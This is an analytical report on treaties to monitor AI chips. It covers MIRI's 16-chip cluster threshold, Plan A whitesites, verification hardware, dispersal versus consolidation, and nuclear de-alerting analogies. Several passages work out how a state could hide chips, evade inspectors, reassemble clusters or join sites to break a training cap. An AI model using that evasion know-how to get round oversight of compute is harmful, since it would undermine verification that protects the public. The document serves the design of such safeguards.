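The article applies to "covered chip clusters", meaning any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. Chips count as one set if they share a location, if the links between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner has networked them to work together. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links inside AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre.

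Under the proposal on the website If Anyone Builds It, companion to a 2025 book that warns against building superintelligence, large data centres would stay where they are and keep their private owners. Their own governments and a new international agency would monitor them to confirm that the chips do only permitted work, such as running old models, or are switched off. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

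The rules for loose chips are lighter. Governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice anyone assembling a new cluster, but owners would not have to register individual chips.

According to the notes, centralising chips is the only feasible option for now, short of destroying them, because current chips are not secure enough to monitor remotely. The notes cite a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that suitable security features would take two to five years to develop. Retrofitting existing chips might take another one or two years. Until then, Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access.

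### Why the threshold is 16 chips

MIRI chose the number to fit its two training thresholds, 10^22 FLOP for monitoring and 10^24 for the ban. It assumes that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can do at about 1,980 trillion operations a second, and that they reach half of that speed:

16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP a second

At this rate, 16 chips take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore enter the monitored range in about a week, but a banned run would be impractical. MIRI calls its assumptions about chip speed optimistic, and DeepSeek's H800s averaged only about 400 trillion operations a second while training V3. At that speed, 16 chips would need five years to reach 10^24.

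Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the threshold would affect few hobbyists. As chips improve, though, it covers smaller machines. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer chips, each equivalent to two and a half H100s, already exceeds it.

One reader of the proposal argued online that the limit of 16 H100s is too strict. The largest known training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s about 1,980 years at half their 16-bit speed. Since existing models have not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough for an undeclared cluster to need about 50 years to match them. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would cut the time for 16 chips to about 200 years, so the reader suggested allowing four times as many chips, or 64.

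The team behind the proposal replied that the disagreement is mostly about the training cap. Their cap is 500 times lower than the training run in the reader's calculation, and under MIRI's assumptions 64 H100s would reach that cap in six months. They would also base the calculation on 8-bit arithmetic.

A tenfold allowance for better algorithms also looks small. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, algorithms improve tenfold in about two years, and the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks threefold each year. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research on algorithms and lets the international agency lower the monitoring threshold, for instance to eight chips.

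The choice between 16 and 64 chips matters mainly for secret training. It makes little difference to an open breakout, because a state's large sites would hold thousands of times as many.

A more serious gap in the original definition allowed an owner to spread chips across thousands of small clusters, each below the threshold, and train one model across them with low-communication methods. If inspectors found one cluster, the owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. Memory limits the size of a model trained this way, but the original definition counted only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and more memory, so an owner could have kept 107 of them in one undeclared cluster.

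In April 2026 MIRI therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By Lucid's rule of eight bytes per weight, that is enough to train a model with about 160 billion weights, around a quarter of V3's size. According to MIRI, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiply the number of clusters needed by five. Technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites, and any technician could report the operation. The cost estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried.

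### Finding sites of different sizes

Large sites are easier to find than small ones and can also break a cap much faster. The second column below gives the judgement in the *If Anyone Builds It* notes. The training times assume the usual 40% efficiency at 16-bit speed.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | How easy to find | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 7 hours | 10 months |
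| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 29 days | 80 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 10 months | 800 years |
| 16 | Challenging | 5 years | 5,000 years |

Power consumption explains much of the difference. The 150 megawatts that xAI requested for Colossus is about as much as a small city uses. At the same rate per chip, 16 H100s would draw 24 kilowatts, roughly the load of three home car chargers. According to the notes, the search for large sites would probably take days or weeks. For small sites, investigators would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, interviews with technicians and police searches.

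The judgements in the table are MIRI's own, and nobody has tested them in a real search. Epoch AI maps data centres using satellite images and permits. It estimated that its map covered 15% of the AI computing power that manufacturers had delivered by November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. TechSpot reports that some facilities don't appear in any news coverage, rumour or existing database. Epoch AI is a small research group working from public information, so intelligence agencies with access to Nvidia's customer records should do much better.

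MIRI would include chips already in use, even though new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject voluntary declaration, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

The notes suggest that an agreement could start with the sites that are easiest to find. States would declare and centralise all sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those above 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. The notes compare this to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. However, the phased schedule would give states more time to hide chips in smaller sites.

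The delay matters more when the cap is lower. After the second stage, an undeclared site of just under 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^24 FLOP in three days, but would need eight years to reach 10^27. A staged start is therefore much safer under an agreement that bans only frontier-scale runs than under one with MIRI's cap.

The deadlines are realistic only for declaring sites. Moving chips could take much longer because the receiving facilities may need more space and power, and xAI's experience in Memphis suggests that adding them could take months.

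### Plan A and its whitesites

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, contains the other detailed plan for consolidation. The group of forecasters is best known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this Plan A and recommends it, but also tries to predict what would follow from the deal.

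Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes how the two countries would take control of the chips. Chip designers and factories would sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides would check this. To find existing chips, investigators would look for large data centres and trace the rest through sales records. Both countries would then move their chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each side could send auditors.

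The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare.

The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. The hidden project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide. It could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in two months, so finding 98.5% of the chips would not be enough to enforce a cap on training runs. Plan A instead aims to keep a secret project from overtaking the open ones. The AI Futures Project calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the open projects would have hundreds of times as many chips. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different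 intuitions about secret projects and that the modelling remains substantially uncertain.

Auditors would also need equipment to check what the chips in a whitesite are doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes one design, in which devices attached to the network cables copy the traffic and the operator commits to a record of its work that it can't change later. The verifier picks random samples from that record and repeats the calculations on isolated computers. If an operator claimed to be running an approved model but was training a new one, the results would not match the record.

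Astral Codex Ten estimates that such equipment would take one to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo estimates that the first installations would cost less than $10 billion, and that the equipment would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If a deal took effect before the equipment was ready, the two countries would have to rely on resident inspectors or switch off some of the chips. According to the UN brief, inspectors can do simpler checks now or soon, such as verifying the amount, location and allocation of computing power.

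### Seizing an intact site

Consolidation mostly helps other governments respond to a breakout. They would know which sites a state had seized, and could concentrate sabotage, cyberattacks or air strikes on a few targets. According to the notes, others could probably shut down a data centre without much collateral damage. The AI Futures Project goes further with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's newer data centres.

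Consolidation does little to slow a breakout. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state with existing chips might build superintelligence too quickly for others to stop it. They kept the chips in their plan so that people could keep using current AI models, and they rely on verification and the political will to enforce the agreement.

If a government took over a privately owned site the size of Colossus 2 with its network intact, it could in theory perform 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and 10^27 FLOP in 27 days.

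The run-time formula gives the largest site that would leave other governments enough time to respond. If they need 60 days, a site can have at most about 490 H100-equivalents under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, or 490,000 under a cap of 10^27. Colossus 2 has more than twice as many as the higher limit. Even these limits would not be enough if the state seized several sites and trained across them over fast fibre.

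Consolidation could speed up a breakout, because some of the reassembly would already be done. If a state had 200 separate sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each, training a 10^27 FLOP model at one of them would take 16 years, and gathering the chips in one place would require up to 1,500 MW of power there. If the state had already moved all the chips to one supervised site under the agreement, it could finish the run in a month. In practice, the effect is probably small, because by Kokotajlo's estimate only about 1% of AI computing power is outside the large data centres.

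The growth of the supervised chip stock is a bigger problem. Kokotajlo warns that if Plan A collapsed after some years, the two countries could resume their race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. With ten times as many chips, a 27-day run would take less than three days.

### Adding delay to a supervised site

Cameras and network monitors stop being useful when the inspectors leave. To slow reassembly after that, an agreement would need measures that take the host time to undo. One option is to use network cards that only the verifier can configure to cap the links between pods. Concentrating the chips would make this cap easier to enforce, because inspectors would have fewer buildings to check, including for stocks of spare cards.

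The time the locks add depends on the size of the crew removing them. Suppose workers reconnect r H100-equivalents a day, and the training run needs K chip-days. If the state starts training after t days, the total time is t + K/(r × t) days. This is shortest when t = √(K/r), so that reconnecting and training take equal time.

The table applies this to a site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 440,000 of the newer chips. It assumes the state has enough spare cards and each worker replaces four cards an hour for ten hours a day. With 1,000 workers and the larger training run, the state reconnects the whole site before the optimal time, so the total is 11 days of reconnecting plus 27 of training.

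| Training run | Network intact | Locked cards, 130 workers | Locked cards, 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Under an hour | 3 days | 1 day |
| 10^27 FLOP | 27 days | 95 days | 38 days |

The state could finish up to 30% sooner by starting the run with the first chips it reconnects and adding the rest later. A large site would probably have hundreds of technicians already, and a government could send more. The delay would be much longer if the state had to buy or make the 440,000 cards first. Storing switches and cables away from the site would have a similar effect.

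The AI Futures Project also wants retrofits that would allow existing chips to run models but not train them. *Plan A* says that parts of this work are in progress but need more effort. How much the retrofits would slow a breakout depends on how long a host would take to remove them and whether removal would damage the chips.

Locked networks conflict with another part of Plan A, which would let companies keep training models inside whitesites, up to a capability limit that both countries would raise together. That training needs fast networks. An agreement could allow full-speed links only for the chips that do permitted research, and lock the rest. Kokotajlo has separately suggested reserving 80% of a company's computing power for serving customers and 20% for research. If only that 20% had fast links at the site in the table, a 10^27 FLOP run on those chips alone would take 133 days. If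 130 workers unlocked the other chips and added them as they went, the run would take about 52 days. With 1,000 workers, it would take about 30.

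## Spreading chips over separate supervised sites

An agreement could also split a state's chips among many supervised sites instead of consolidating them, with each site too small for a frontier training run. A state that expelled the inspectors would have to gather the chips in one place, train across distant sites, or wait years for a run to finish.

### Twenty sites of 5,000 chips

Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100s and keeps 5,000 at each of 20 sites, where they run existing models. A forbidden training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, would take 14.6 million chip-days at 40% efficiency. All the chips together would finish it in 146 days, but a single site would need eight years.

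Power is the main obstacle to gathering the chips in one place. Lorries could clear all 20 sites in about a week, but the combined cluster needs 150 MW and each site draws only 7.5 MW. No site could take the chips from the others, so the state needs another building. As in the earlier example of 100,000 stored chips, training could start after 28 days in a prepared hall or 122 days in a converted factory.

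The switches from the 20 sites would also not be enough to join all the chips in one large, fast network. Two layers of modern switches can connect 5,000 chips, but Colossus used three layers to connect 100,000. The state would have to get the third layer of switches elsewhere or accept slower links between the 20 groups of chips.

Fibre can join the sites without moving the racks. With the usual averaging method, each site sends about 2.5 TB per training step for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3. To send that in one second of a ten-second step, a site needs about 20 terabits a second, or some 50 ports of 400 gigabits each. WhiteFiber's test link carried more than five times as much. If the sites already have fibre and the state has the optical equipment in stock, engineers might need a week to install it, though that is a guess. At the 96% efficiency that Nvidia reported for training across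 two sites, the run would take 152 days.

Laying new fibre would take longer. If the sites form a ring with 50 kilometres between neighbours, the state needs 1,000 kilometres of cable. Twenty crews that each lay two kilometres a day would finish in 25 days, which is still faster than converting a factory.

If the lines between sites are slow, the state can use low-communication training. Suppose each site has a 25 Gbit/s line and compresses its updates as heavily as the Covenant-72B project did. For a model the size of V3, each site would download about 350 GB from the other 19 after every 30 steps. The download takes less than two minutes, compared with five minutes of computing, so the line is fast enough. By Epoch AI's rule for separate groups, 20 sites need about 1.8 times as much computation as a single cluster, which lengthens the run to 262 days.

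| Route | Before training starts | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intact site of 100,000, for comparison | 1 day | 146 days | 147 days |
| Twenty sites on fast fibre | 7 days | 152 days | 159 days |
| Chips moved to a prepared hall | 28 days | 146 days | 174 days |
| Twenty sites on 25 Gbit/s lines | 2 days | 262 days | 264 days |
| Chips moved to a converted factory | 122 days | 146 days | 268 days |
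| One site of 5,000 working alone | 1 day | 8 years | 8 years |

Dispersal therefore adds between 12 days and four months in this example. The state can shorten the slowest routes by combining them. While builders convert the factory, the chips can train over the slow lines until lorries collect them on day 96. By then they have done the equivalent of 52 days of full-speed training. After the move, the state finishes on day 216, about ten weeks later than with one intact site.

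### When dispersal adds time and when it doesn't

A state will pick whichever route is quickest, so a rough formula for its breakout time is:

breakout time = the shortest of n × T, G + T, and J + p × T

Here n is the number of equal sites, and T is the training time if the whole stock of chips were in one cluster. G is the time to gather the chips, J is the time to join the sites, and p is the penalty for training across them. An agreement has to make all three terms long, because the state needs only one of them to be short.

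Smaller sites make training at one location impractically slow, but they lengthen joint training across sites only a little. The figures below apply Epoch AI's rule and assume that the lines between sites are fast enough for compressed updates.

| Sites | H100s per site | One site alone | All sites together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 8 years | 9 months |
| 100 | 1,000 | 40 years | 12 months |
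| 1,000 | 100 | 400 years | 18 months |

Making the sites 50 times smaller only doubles the time for the joint run. The figure for 1,000 sites extrapolates far beyond the experiments behind the rule and could be badly wrong in either direction. Memory would become an obstacle only at very small sites, since by Lucid Computing's rule 67 H100s can hold a full copy of a V3-sized model during training.

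To shorten the time needed to gather the chips, the state could bring them to five hubs of 20,000, joined by fibre. Each hub would need 30 MW, whereas a single hall would need 150 MW. A 30 MW supply is easier to find and to pass off as ordinary industrial capacity. Inspectors would therefore have to look for idle power and cooling at sites that contain no AI chips.

Slow lines add time only if the state can't upgrade them quickly. Serving text from 5,000 chips takes about 0.8 Gbit/s, by MIRI's estimate of 20 KB/s per chip, so an agreement could allow each site a single 1 Gbit/s line. Downloading the compressed updates would then take about 47 minutes per round instead of two. The sites would have to wait, or exchange updates about a tenth as often, which would probably make the model somewhat worse. But if the line is an optical fibre, new equipment at its ends can make it thousands of times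 faster. A site that depends on a radio or satellite link would be much harder to join to the others.

Under a low cap, spreading chips over sites of 5,000 is almost useless, because a single site could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in six days without moving chips or linking to other sites.

Dispersal is most useful when both the chip stock and the forbidden run are large. With a million H100s in one cluster, the example run would take 15 days. If the chips were split among 200 sites of 5,000, the state would have to find 1,500 MW in one place or link the sites, and either could take longer than the training. Most of this benefit disappears if fast fibre already connects the sites.

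Scher and Thiergart use the same site size as an example when they warn that dispersed chips could carry out a large run together. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to tracking buildings.

### Placing chips within a rival's reach

An agreement can also place chips in different countries. If ten of the 20 sites were in countries that refused to return the chips, a state that broke the agreement would have 50,000 left and need 292 days. With 18 sites abroad, it would have 10,000 and need four years. The delay lasts only as long as the state can't recover the chips by force or pressure.

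The AI Futures Project builds its Plan A around the threat that the United States and China could each disable the other's AI chips. According to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, an analysis by the research group Forethought, the United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each country's chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. Either side could carry out the threat by withholding the messages or destroying the buildings.

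The messages would allow a quick, bloodless response, but they depend on secure chips. Each chip would have to verify that a message really came from the rival and stop working if none arrived. A state that secretly found a way around this check could keep its chips running, and the rival would have to use force instead.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also relies on the threat of attack but leaves data centres on their owners' territory. Under this arrangement, which the paper calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would respond to a bid for AI dominance with espionage, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres and their supply chains, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to build AI data centres far from cities,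 so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Remote siting lengthens a breakout only if a rival attacks, because it doesn't reduce the number of chips a state can use or force the state to reassemble anything. Plan A's siting gives the rival an easier target and keeps any fighting off the owner's soil. It also makes Mongolia and Canada likely battlefields, and both would have to agree to that.

Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall but doubts that the threat would work. One objection is that, by 2033, a few days could be too long to spend confirming a breach. Plan A slows software progress from about 2030 while computing power keeps growing, roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought mainly fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop more capable successors. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much computing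 power makes such an explosion about five times faster. From this, Forethought calculates that an explosion would be 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033.

Forethought also points out that a violator could prepare to defend its data centres, for instance by flying in troops. To prevent this, it suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres abroad. Choosing locations is harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up and some of its data centres were within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, neither country could disable all of them alone.

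Its main doubt is whether a government would carry out the attack. Suppose the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres. The United States would destroy China's in return, and might already have copied its new model's weights somewhere safe. China would have lost its own data centres without catching up. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which works because fear of retaliation keeps countries from attacking, this plan needs a country to attack despite that fear.

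The plan also lets countries keep chips in "cold storage" outside the threatened sites. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 80% of the stored chips and China 8%, compared with 35% and 20% of the working chips in 2040. A full exchange of attacks would therefore reduce China's computing power from more than half of America's to a tenth. Countries would rebuild from their stored chips, so the one with the most would have the best chance of rebuilding first.

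One possible fix, according to Forethought, is to let highly reliable AI systems launch the attack without human approval. This would remove hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both economies.

False alarms are a serious possibility because a breach may be hard to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticising the AI Futures Project's plan, argues that nuclear deterrence benefits from radar that can detect incoming missiles, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. It also objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before they lead to destruction. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms, and a government that relied less on AI chips might even gain from mutual destruction.

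One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better system of governance. The author argued that research transparency and the threat of destruction would still be a significant improvement on today's situation. The reply does not address the complaint that governments might refuse to sign. Thomas Larsen, another author, acknowledges in a follow-up to *Plan A* that the team is still very uncertain about the best strategy.

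These objections are weaker against a simple training cap. If the stock stays at 100,000 chips and the forbidden run takes five months, a week of deliberation uses up little of that time. Expelled inspectors and lorries full of racks are also clearer signals than a disputed research result.

### Dispersal and consolidation compared

Dispersal requires many more inspectors. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays. Two posts at each of 20 sites would take 200 people, while six posts at one large site would take 30. Checking what the chips are doing would also require equipment at every site. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that combines special hardware in the data centres with one mutually verified data centre for confidential calculations. The 20 sites could probably share that central data centre.

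Chips that report their own location could replace some inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe measuring how quickly a chip, or a processor added to it, responds to servers around the world. Given the speed of signals in fibre, a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away. The check would detect a chip moved across a country but not one moved across a city. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could also fake the answer.

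Small losses are easier to hide when the chips are spread over many sites. If 1% of the chips disappeared from each of the 20 sites, every site would lose 50, less than one rack. Removing the same 1,000 chips from one large site would mean taking 16 racks past the same guards. The 1,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month, though they would need 40 years for the run in the example.

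Guards also have to protect the models. Each site that serves a model needs a copy of its weights, so 20 sites give thieves 20 places to try. Plan A's data centres would search people for USB drives and have outside connections so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, according to Astral Codex Ten. Connections that slow would be hard to achieve for a model the size of V3, because the 1 Gbit/s line that lets 5,000 chips serve text could carry out V3's 671 GB of weights in an hour and a half. Guards would therefore have to check what the line carries as well as its speed.

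Running 20 sites probably costs only a little more than running one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that differences in labour and land costs between countries have little effect on a data centre's economics, because computing equipment makes up most of the investment and costs about the same everywhere. Delay matters more, since a one-year delay costs an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices. Splitting up existing large sites could therefore be expensive if the chips sat idle while owners prepared new buildings, although small sites are easier to power.

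A large site is an easier target. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect very large data-centre campuses to become high-value military targets. Missiles can disable data centres. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres knocked some American military systems offline. An attacker would have to hit 10 of the 20 dispersed sites to halve the computing power. But if the sites train together over fibre, the attacker could cut the cables instead. That might force the state back to slow lines and add more than three months to the training run, with less risk of escalation than bombing.

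| | Twenty sites of 5,000 | One site of 100,000 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors needed | About 200 | About 30 | Reasoning, with assumed staffing |
| Visibility of a breach | Expelled inspectors, then lorries or new generators; a switch to fibre shows little | Expelled inspectors; nothing has to move | Evidence that aerial images show generators; otherwise reasoning |
| Reassembly time | About 1 week by existing fibre, 4 weeks in a prepared hall, 4 months in a factory | Hours to days | Evidence for building times and two-site training; reasoning for the totals |
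| Hidden diversion | A 1% loss is less than one rack per site | A 1% loss is 16 racks from one site | Reasoning |
| Theft | Twenty sites to guard, each with model weights | One site to guard | Reasoning |
| Running cost | Slightly higher; 7.5 MW per site | Lower; 150 MW in one place | Evidence that equipment dominates investment; reasoning for the comparison |
| Ease of disabling | Harder, unless cutting cables is enough | Easier | Evidence that missiles can disable data centres; reasoning for the comparison |

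## Storing network parts away from the chips

An agreement could leave chips in place and move the parts that connect them into a cluster to separate storage. A state that broke the agreement would have to recover or replace those parts before it could train at full speed. Nuclear powers have done something similar with warheads since 1991, so there are published estimates of how long such steps take to undo. There is also a long-running debate about what happens if both sides rush to undo them.

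### Taking nuclear weapons off alert

De-alerting means lengthening the time between a decision to launch a nuclear weapon and the launch, usually through a physical change to the weapon. Its main purpose is to prevent mistakes. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, describe how Russian radar crews detected an unexpected rocket off Norway in January 1995. President Yeltsin conferred with his advisers while holding the electronic case used to order a launch. After about eight minutes, officers concluded that the rocket, a research probe for studying the northern lights, was no threat.

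The largest de-alerting steps came as the Soviet Union was breaking up. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that American bombers would come off alert. The next day, the Defense Secretary told the crews of 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles to stand down (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts*, 1991). The Pentagon's written order, *Reducing the United States Nuclear Arsenal*, required crews to remove the bombers' weapons and put them in secure storage. Crews also pinned open the safety switches on the Minuteman IIs to prevent remote launch. A week later, President Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines, and promised to keep Soviet bombers at low readiness.

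The American steps took only a few days to carry out, and some would be nearly as quick to reverse. A commission cited by War on the Rocks, a defence-policy website, found that crews could re-arm the bombers within 48 hours. Other steps take much longer to undo. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas 2001), a report for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, estimates the delays for several of them. *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons* (Kristensen and McKinzie 2012), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the steps governments have taken.

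| Step | Time to reverse | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles away from the other country | Seconds | Blair and colleagues |
| Disable truck-mounted launchers | At least a few hours | Blair and colleagues |
| Disable a missile's power or guidance | Hours, or days at most | Karas |
| Keep submarines at sea on reduced alert | About 18 hours | Blair and colleagues |
| Store bombers' weapons separately | Up to 48 hours | War on the Rocks |
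| Remove warheads from missiles | Hours to days for one missile, weeks to months for tens or hundreds | Karas |
| Drop the B-1B bomber's nuclear role | Up to six months | Kristensen and McKinzie |

The work of refitting a weapon's missing part matters more than how far away the part is stored. In *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, Nunn and Blair (1997) suggested removing the guidance units from America's MX missiles and storing them inside the same silos. Karas expected that if Russia returned warheads to its missiles on a large scale, reinstalling them would take longer than transporting them. He also quotes Blair's estimate that reloading the whole American land-based force would take years, because the air force had too few vehicles, warhead bays, installation tools and trained crews. A government could shorten that delay by buying equipment and training crews in advance.

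### Warheads removed under treaties

Arms treaties have produced a similar reserve. Between 2005 and 2009, the United States reduced nearly all its Minuteman III missiles to one warhead each and cut the average load on its Pacific submarine missiles from six warheads to four. According to Kristensen and McKinzie, it kept the ability to put warheads back. In 2001, the Pentagon planned to hold removed warheads in a "Responsive Force". An official said that restoring them would take "at the very least weeks but likely months and even years".

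Russia had little or no capacity to add warheads to its missiles, so the same limits left the United States with more room to expand. Karas suggests that Russia may have wanted to delay destroying old missiles partly as insurance against this advantage. An agreement that counted only connected AI chips would create the same problem, because the state with the largest stock of disconnected chips and spare network parts could expand its training capacity fastest if the agreement collapsed.

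### The race to re-alert

The main objection to de-alerting is that it could make a crisis more dangerous. If both sides have stored their warheads, each may fear that the other is secretly putting them back, and hurry to do the same. Whoever finishes first may be tempted to destroy the other's weapons while they are still unusable. The US government's 2010 nuclear review kept US missiles on alert for this reason, warning of "giving an adversary the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete" (quoted by NTI, a nuclear-security organisation).

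Kristensen and McKinzie call this a straw man. They point out that both countries already plan to bring more weapons to readiness in a crisis, for example by sending extra submarines to sea, so the race could happen anyway. They add that a race lasting three months is much safer than one lasting three hours.

They also argue that striking first would remain too risky. Suppose each side has ten missiles with ten warheads each, and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each enemy missile. The chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that at least one survives and can hit ten cities. Kristensen and McKinzie calculate that, with the real forces of 2012, about 37 Russian warheads would survive an American surprise attack even if every Russian weapon were off alert. Those warheads could cause more than 115 million casualties if used against American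 cities.

Karas is less confident. He agrees that a delay gives leaders time to correct misunderstandings, and compares it to two gunslingers who have left their guns with the barkeeper and can cool off before a fight. But he insists that both sides must take about the same time to re-arm, and he found no de-alerting measure that convincingly met all his criteria. Kristensen and McKinzie reply that none of the steps since 1991 proved destabilising. That record mostly covers putting weapons into storage, however, and they describe no crisis in which a state took them out again.

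### Which parts of a cluster come apart

Whether the approach would work for AI hardware depends on which part is stored. The estimates below are for a site with 100,000 accelerators and the same crew as before, 130 people working ten hours a day. They exclude testing and rest on assumed times for each task, because there seems to be no published trial of such a refit.

| Part | Can crews remove it undamaged? | Can a state buy replacements? | Refitting time |
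|---|---|---|---|
| Optical transceivers, up to 600,000 | Yes, by hand | Yes, though a large order could take months | About 15 days |
| Network switches, about 3,900 | Yes | Yes, but few companies make the fastest | About 19 days |
| Cables between racks, about 300,000 | Yes | Yes, easily | About 19 days |
| NVLink switch trays, about 12,500 | Yes, they slide out | Only from Nvidia | 2 to 3 days |
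| NVLink backplanes in about 1,400 racks | Yes, with some risk to the connectors | Only from Nvidia and its suppliers | About 3 weeks |
| Power shelves, pumps and chillers | Yes, but the chips stop working | Yes, with long waits for large units | Days for shelves, weeks for chillers |
| High-bandwidth memory | No | Not as a part that a data centre can fit | Impractical |

**Transceivers** plug into ports on switches and network cards. A link needs one at each end, though some modules serve two links. The table allows two minutes for each module, including cleaning and reconnecting the fibre. At about 100 grams each, 600,000 modules weigh 60 tonnes, so three lorries could carry them. Storing them 50 or 500 kilometres away would make little difference to the rebuilding time.

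The switch estimate assumes that each switch handles 128 links of 400 gigabits a second. Mounting a switch takes two hours of labour, and reconnecting the fibres takes two minutes per port. The owner could shorten the job by labelling every fibre when the switches are removed.

An agreement could also require storing only the roughly 780 switches in the top layer. This would split the site into separate groups of up to about 8,000 chips, and the chips within each group would still be fully connected. A group that size would need almost ten years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP but less than four days for one of 10^24 FLOP. Refitting the top layer would take about four days, compared with about 19 days for all the switches.

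**Racks of 72 accelerators** need different treatment because copper connections along the back of the rack and nine trays of NVLink switches join the chips. Removing the trays would cut the fast links inside the rack, and an ordinary supplier could not replace them. The trays are quick to put back, however, so removing them would add much less delay if the owner could seize the stored trays. The NVLink switches in H100 servers can't be removed this way because they are soldered to the circuit board that carries the eight accelerators.

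Removing power or cooling equipment stops inference as well as training, so it makes sense only for chips meant to stay idle under an agreement. Separating high-bandwidth memory from the processor would probably ruin both, and reassembly would need a specialised packaging plant.

If the transceivers, switches and cables were all in storage, refitting them would take about 53,000 person-hours, or 40 days for 130 people. A thousand people could do it in under a week. The work takes ordinary data-centre skills, so a state would not face the shortage of specialist crews that made Blair's estimate for American missiles so long.

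According to the essay on continuing reinforcement learning under inspection, governments could securely remove the links between racks with a year's notice. It suggests replacing them with copper connections that carry about 100 MB/s. This assessment covers how soon the measure could start, and the essay doesn't estimate how long an owner would take to reverse the measure.

The replacement lines would also let a state start low-communication training while its crews worked on the refit. By Epoch AI's rule, 780 groups of 128 chips would train at about a quarter of full speed. If their updates fitted through the slow lines, the state would lose only about 14 days of training during a 19-day refit.

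### What a stored warhead and a stored switch have in common

Warheads and network parts can both be fitted quickly once they arrive, so the delay depends heavily on whether the owner can get hold of them. A government can't buy warheads, and making new ones requires closely watched materials, whereas network switches are ordinary commercial goods. A state could order a second set of switches for a real inference centre, or take them from telecommunications companies after breaking the agreement. Chinese companies are among the largest makers of optical transceivers, so China could replace those more easily than many other countries.

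The replacements can be slower than the originals. In the earlier example of a model with one trillion weights, a 72-chip rack needed about half a second to exchange gradients at 100 GB/s per chip, and at a quarter of that rate it would need a little over two seconds. A training step with ten seconds of computing would then take about 16% longer, which a state in a hurry would probably accept. The NVLink trays are much harder to replace, since an ordinary network offers only about a ninth of their speed.

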